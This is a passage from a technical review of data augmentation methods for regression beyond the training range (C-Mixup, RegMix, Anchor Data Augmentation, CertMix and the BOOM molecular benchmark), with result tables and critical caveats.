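Five other tests involved a distribution shift. The first uses images of rotated clothes whose colour goes with the angle in training and against it in testing. For the other four, the table gives the result on the worst-predicted domain:

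| Prediction task | What is new in testing | Measure | ERM | Mixup | C-Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of clothes | reversed colours | error | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.146 |
| Violent crime | US states | error | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.146 |
| Reaction time of gamers | leagues | error | 10.18 | 9.21 | 7.36 |
| Wealth from satellite images | countries | correlation | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Binding of drugs to proteins | years | correlation | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.458 |

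C-Mixup again did best on every task, and it mostly reduced error by more than it did on familiar data, by up to 28% for the gamers. A plausible reason is that, like LISA, it often mixes examples with similar labels from different domains. On the crime data, plain Mixup achieved 70% of C-Mixup's improvement.

These results don't show that C-Mixup helps a model predict values outside its training range. A new state or league can be unfamiliar to the model and still have crime rates or reaction times within that range, and the test cases were not chosen for having labels outside it.

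#### RegMix

RegMix compares inputs after all, but it learns how far each example's mixing should reach. It works in rounds:

1. A small network, the controller, proposes a number of nearest neighbours for every training example, chosen from a list such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Zero means no mixing.
2. From these proposals RegMix draws 20 complete sets of choices, and it trains a new model for each set on the original and mixed examples.
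3. It measures each model's loss on separate validation examples, and adjusts the controller to favour the choices that led to low losses.

The search takes hours even for a few hundred training examples. *RegMix* reports these root-mean-square errors, again comparable only within a row:

| Prediction task | ERM | Mixup | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 0.544 | 0.540 | 0.525 |
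| Demand for rental bikes | 393 | 393 | 369 |
| Thickness of semiconductor layers | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| The same, from simulated measurements | 15.7 | 13.8 | 13.5 |

For the semiconductors, where the input is a spectrum of reflected light, plain Mixup accounted for more than 80% of the gain. Mixing even distant examples helped, as one would expect if the relation between input and output is close to linear. The choice of neighbours accounted for about 80% of the gain for air pollution and nearly all of it for bikes.

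The comparison with ERM slightly favours RegMix, which tunes a separate choice for every training example to the validation set. That set is half as large as the training set in the pollution task and two-thirds as large in the other three, and an ERM model could have trained on those examples. *RegMix* also reports no test under a distribution shift. If the validation examples come from inside the training range, the search can't favour choices that help beyond it.

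#### Anchor Data Augmentation

The third method can move examples outward. In 2023, Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, adapted a technique from causal statistics that makes linear regression robust to shifts. They sort the examples into clusters and move each one along the line through its cluster's centre. If $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the average input and label of the cluster, their formula simplifies to

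$$\tilde x=c_x+\frac{x-c_x}{\sqrt\gamma},\qquad \tilde y=c_y+\frac{y-c_y}{\sqrt\gamma}$$

A γ above 1 pulls the example towards the centre, and a γ below 1 pushes it away, possibly out of the cluster's hull. The method draws γ uniformly between 1/*a* and *a* for some chosen *a* above 1, so a fraction 1/(*a* + 1) of the draws push outward. With *a* = 2, one in three draws pushes outward, and the largest push increases the distance from the centre by 41%. The inward moves still outweigh the outward ones, so the variance within a cluster falls by 8% on average.

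Only the outermost clusters can produce examples outside the training range. A narrower cluster gives these examples more accurate labels but keeps them closer to the training range. Suppose a cluster on the cubic contains only the examples at 3 and 4. The largest push moves the example at 4 to 4.21 and labels it 71.7, while the true value is 74.5. This error is smaller than the noise in El-Laham and colleagues' experiment. If the cluster instead contains the examples at 0 and 4, the largest push moves the example at 4 to 4.83 and labels it 77, while the true value is 113.

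Schneider and colleagues repeated C-Mixup's tests on familiar and shifted data. They describe their method as competitive or better, with marginal gains on some datasets. It also takes far less computation than RegMix because it needs only clustering, with no search.

### Designing shapes beyond the catalogue

ExtraMix, a method for molecules, tries to cover values outside the training range by extending both the latent vectors and the labels beyond the observed ones. If the labels are extended linearly, their error grows with distance from the data. On the cubic, linear labels for inputs above 4 would fall even lower than the straight line that a ReLU network tends to follow there.

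Wang (2026), in *CertMix*, avoids the problem by computing the property of every new example. The task is to design metamaterials, whose stiffness comes from a small repeating pattern of solid and gaps. Given a desired stiffness, the method looks for a pattern that has it:

1. Train one small network for each of 50 known patterns. For any point, the network gives the distance to the surface of the solid, with a minus sign inside it.
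2. Combine the parameters $w_i$ of these networks into a new network with parameters $\sum_i\alpha_iw_i$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1.
3. Calculate the stiffness of the new pattern with a physical simulation, and adjust the weights until it matches the target.

The latent vectors here are the networks' parameters, and all the networks start training from the same initial values so that their parameters are comparable. When Wang started each network from different values, the typical error rose from 0.0013 to 0.536.

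If the weights can't be negative, as in convex mixing, the search can't reach far beyond the known patterns. For targets outside the known range by 25% to 50% of its width, convex mixing had an error of 1.36, with each property standardised, compared with 0.0015 for affine mixing, which allows negative weights.

#### Why unrestricted mixing fails

That figure depends on a restriction. Affine weights can be huge and still add up to 1, and with huge weights the combined network may no longer describe a sensible shape. A single unit that computes a sine, as the units in these networks do, is enough to see why. Take two units with inputs 0.2 and 0.4, whose outputs are 0.199 and 0.389:

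| Weights | Combined input | Sine of the combined input | Same weights applied to the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| −9 and 10 | 2.2 | 0.81 | 2.11 |

Combining the inputs gives nearly the same result as combining the outputs when the weights are small. With large weights, the two results are mostly unrelated, and the output no longer follows the trend between the examples.

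Wang measures this disagreement for whole shapes. If $s_w$ is the distance function of the network with parameters *w*, the mismatch is

$$m(\alpha)=\Big\lVert s_{\sum_i\alpha_iw_i}-\sum_i\alpha_is_{w_i}\Big\rVert_1$$

The search starts from the best convex combination, then allows negative weights but penalises mismatch. The penalty keeps the search within a trust region, where parameters and shapes combine in the same way. It reduced the worst-case error from 1.31, about as bad as that of convex mixing, to 0.026. Across 400 random combinations, ranking by mismatch also closely matched ranking by the true error in the property, so mismatch gives a useful warning before anyone runs the simulation.

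#### The simulation supplies the labels

CertMix produces correct examples outside the known range, but it doesn't use a trained model to predict values there. The simulation runs at every step of the search and corrects errors from the mixing. When Wang mixed pairs of patterns, the stiffness differed from a linear estimate by 4% on average between the two patterns and by 11% beyond them, so labels estimated linearly instead of computed would have had errors of that size.

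The method also uses the errors of earlier designs to set an upper limit on the error of each design. The limits were meant to hold for 90% of designs and held for 95.8%. The guarantee assumes that new targets are of the same kind as the targets of the earlier designs, so it too covers only familiar kinds of extrapolation.

One could train an ordinary predictor on the new patterns generated by expansion, using their stiffness, computed from physics, as labels. The predictor would then no longer have to extrapolate to predict values in the range these examples cover.

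### Adding real extreme examples

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) measured how much correct examples from beyond the training range can help models predict the properties of molecules. Their benchmark covers ten properties calculated by quantum chemistry. For each property, they estimated how common each value is and kept the molecules with the rarest values, usually the very high and very low ones, out of the training set. These molecules made up 10% of the data for most properties. As in Segal and colleagues' tests of transduction, the split is based on property values rather than structure.

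No model did well on all ten properties. Even the best one had an average error three times as high on the extreme molecules as on ordinary ones. But the difficulty varied a great deal between properties, as these root-mean-square errors show:

| Model | Heat capacity, ordinary | Heat capacity, extreme | Dipole moment, ordinary | Dipole moment, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.38 | 3.36 | 0.67 | 2.90 |
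| Simple neural network | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 2.39 |
| GotenNet, which uses 3D structure | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 2.17 |

The forest and the simple network used the same description of each molecule and predicted ordinary heat capacities equally well. On extreme ones, the forest's error was nearly six times the network's. A forest can't predict values outside the range of its training labels, but a network can continue a trend, and heat capacity follows a simple one because it roughly adds up over a molecule's atoms. The dipole moment depends on how charge is arranged in space, and none of the three models predicted its extremes well.

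Improving predictions inside the training range did not improve them outside it. Pretraining three chemical language models on large collections of unlabelled molecules lowered their errors on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35% on average but made almost no difference on extreme ones.

#### A few thousand molecules

Antoniuk and colleagues then added extreme molecules to the training data of a standard network called Chemprop. They split 10,000 extreme molecules evenly into a test set and a pool, and added between 100 and 5,000 molecules from the pool to the training data. Predictions for the test molecules improved on seven of the eight properties, and the improvement was sizeable even when the added molecules made up only 4% of the data. The exception was the dipole moment, probably because Chemprop has no information about the molecule's three-dimensional shape.

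The added molecules come from the same extremes as the test molecules, so they bring that region inside the training distribution, as Antoniuk and colleagues point out. The model is therefore not extrapolating, but the result does show that the network needed only examples from that region to predict most of these values.

#### What a synthetic substitute would need

The small share suggests that an augmentation method wouldn't have to produce many artificial examples, but they would have to be good. Each molecule added in the experiment had a possible structure and a label from a quantum-chemical calculation. The experiment didn't test inaccurate labels, so it doesn't show how inaccurate they could be before the extra examples did harm.

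Pseudo-labels look particularly unpromising for predicting values outside the training range. When Antoniuk and colleagues plotted predictions against true values, the weaker models typically produced an S-shaped curve. Their predictions for extreme molecules clustered at the top or bottom of the curve, hardly beyond the values seen in training. A second model trained on these predictions would learn to level off at the same values.

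Simulated labels don't have this defect. Antoniuk and colleagues describe earlier projects in which a generative model proposed new molecules, a simulation calculated their properties, and the results were added to the training data before the next round. In one project, three rounds lowered the prediction error by 83% on molecules held back from the whole search. Another project looked at oscillator strength, which measures how strongly a molecule absorbs or emits light. The highest value in the original data was 9.3, and the generator reached 13.0 without the simulations and 27.7 with them.

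The S-shaped predictions may be good enough to guide such a search. A model that ranks the extreme molecules roughly correctly can identify which to simulate next, even if its predicted values are all too close to the ordinary range.
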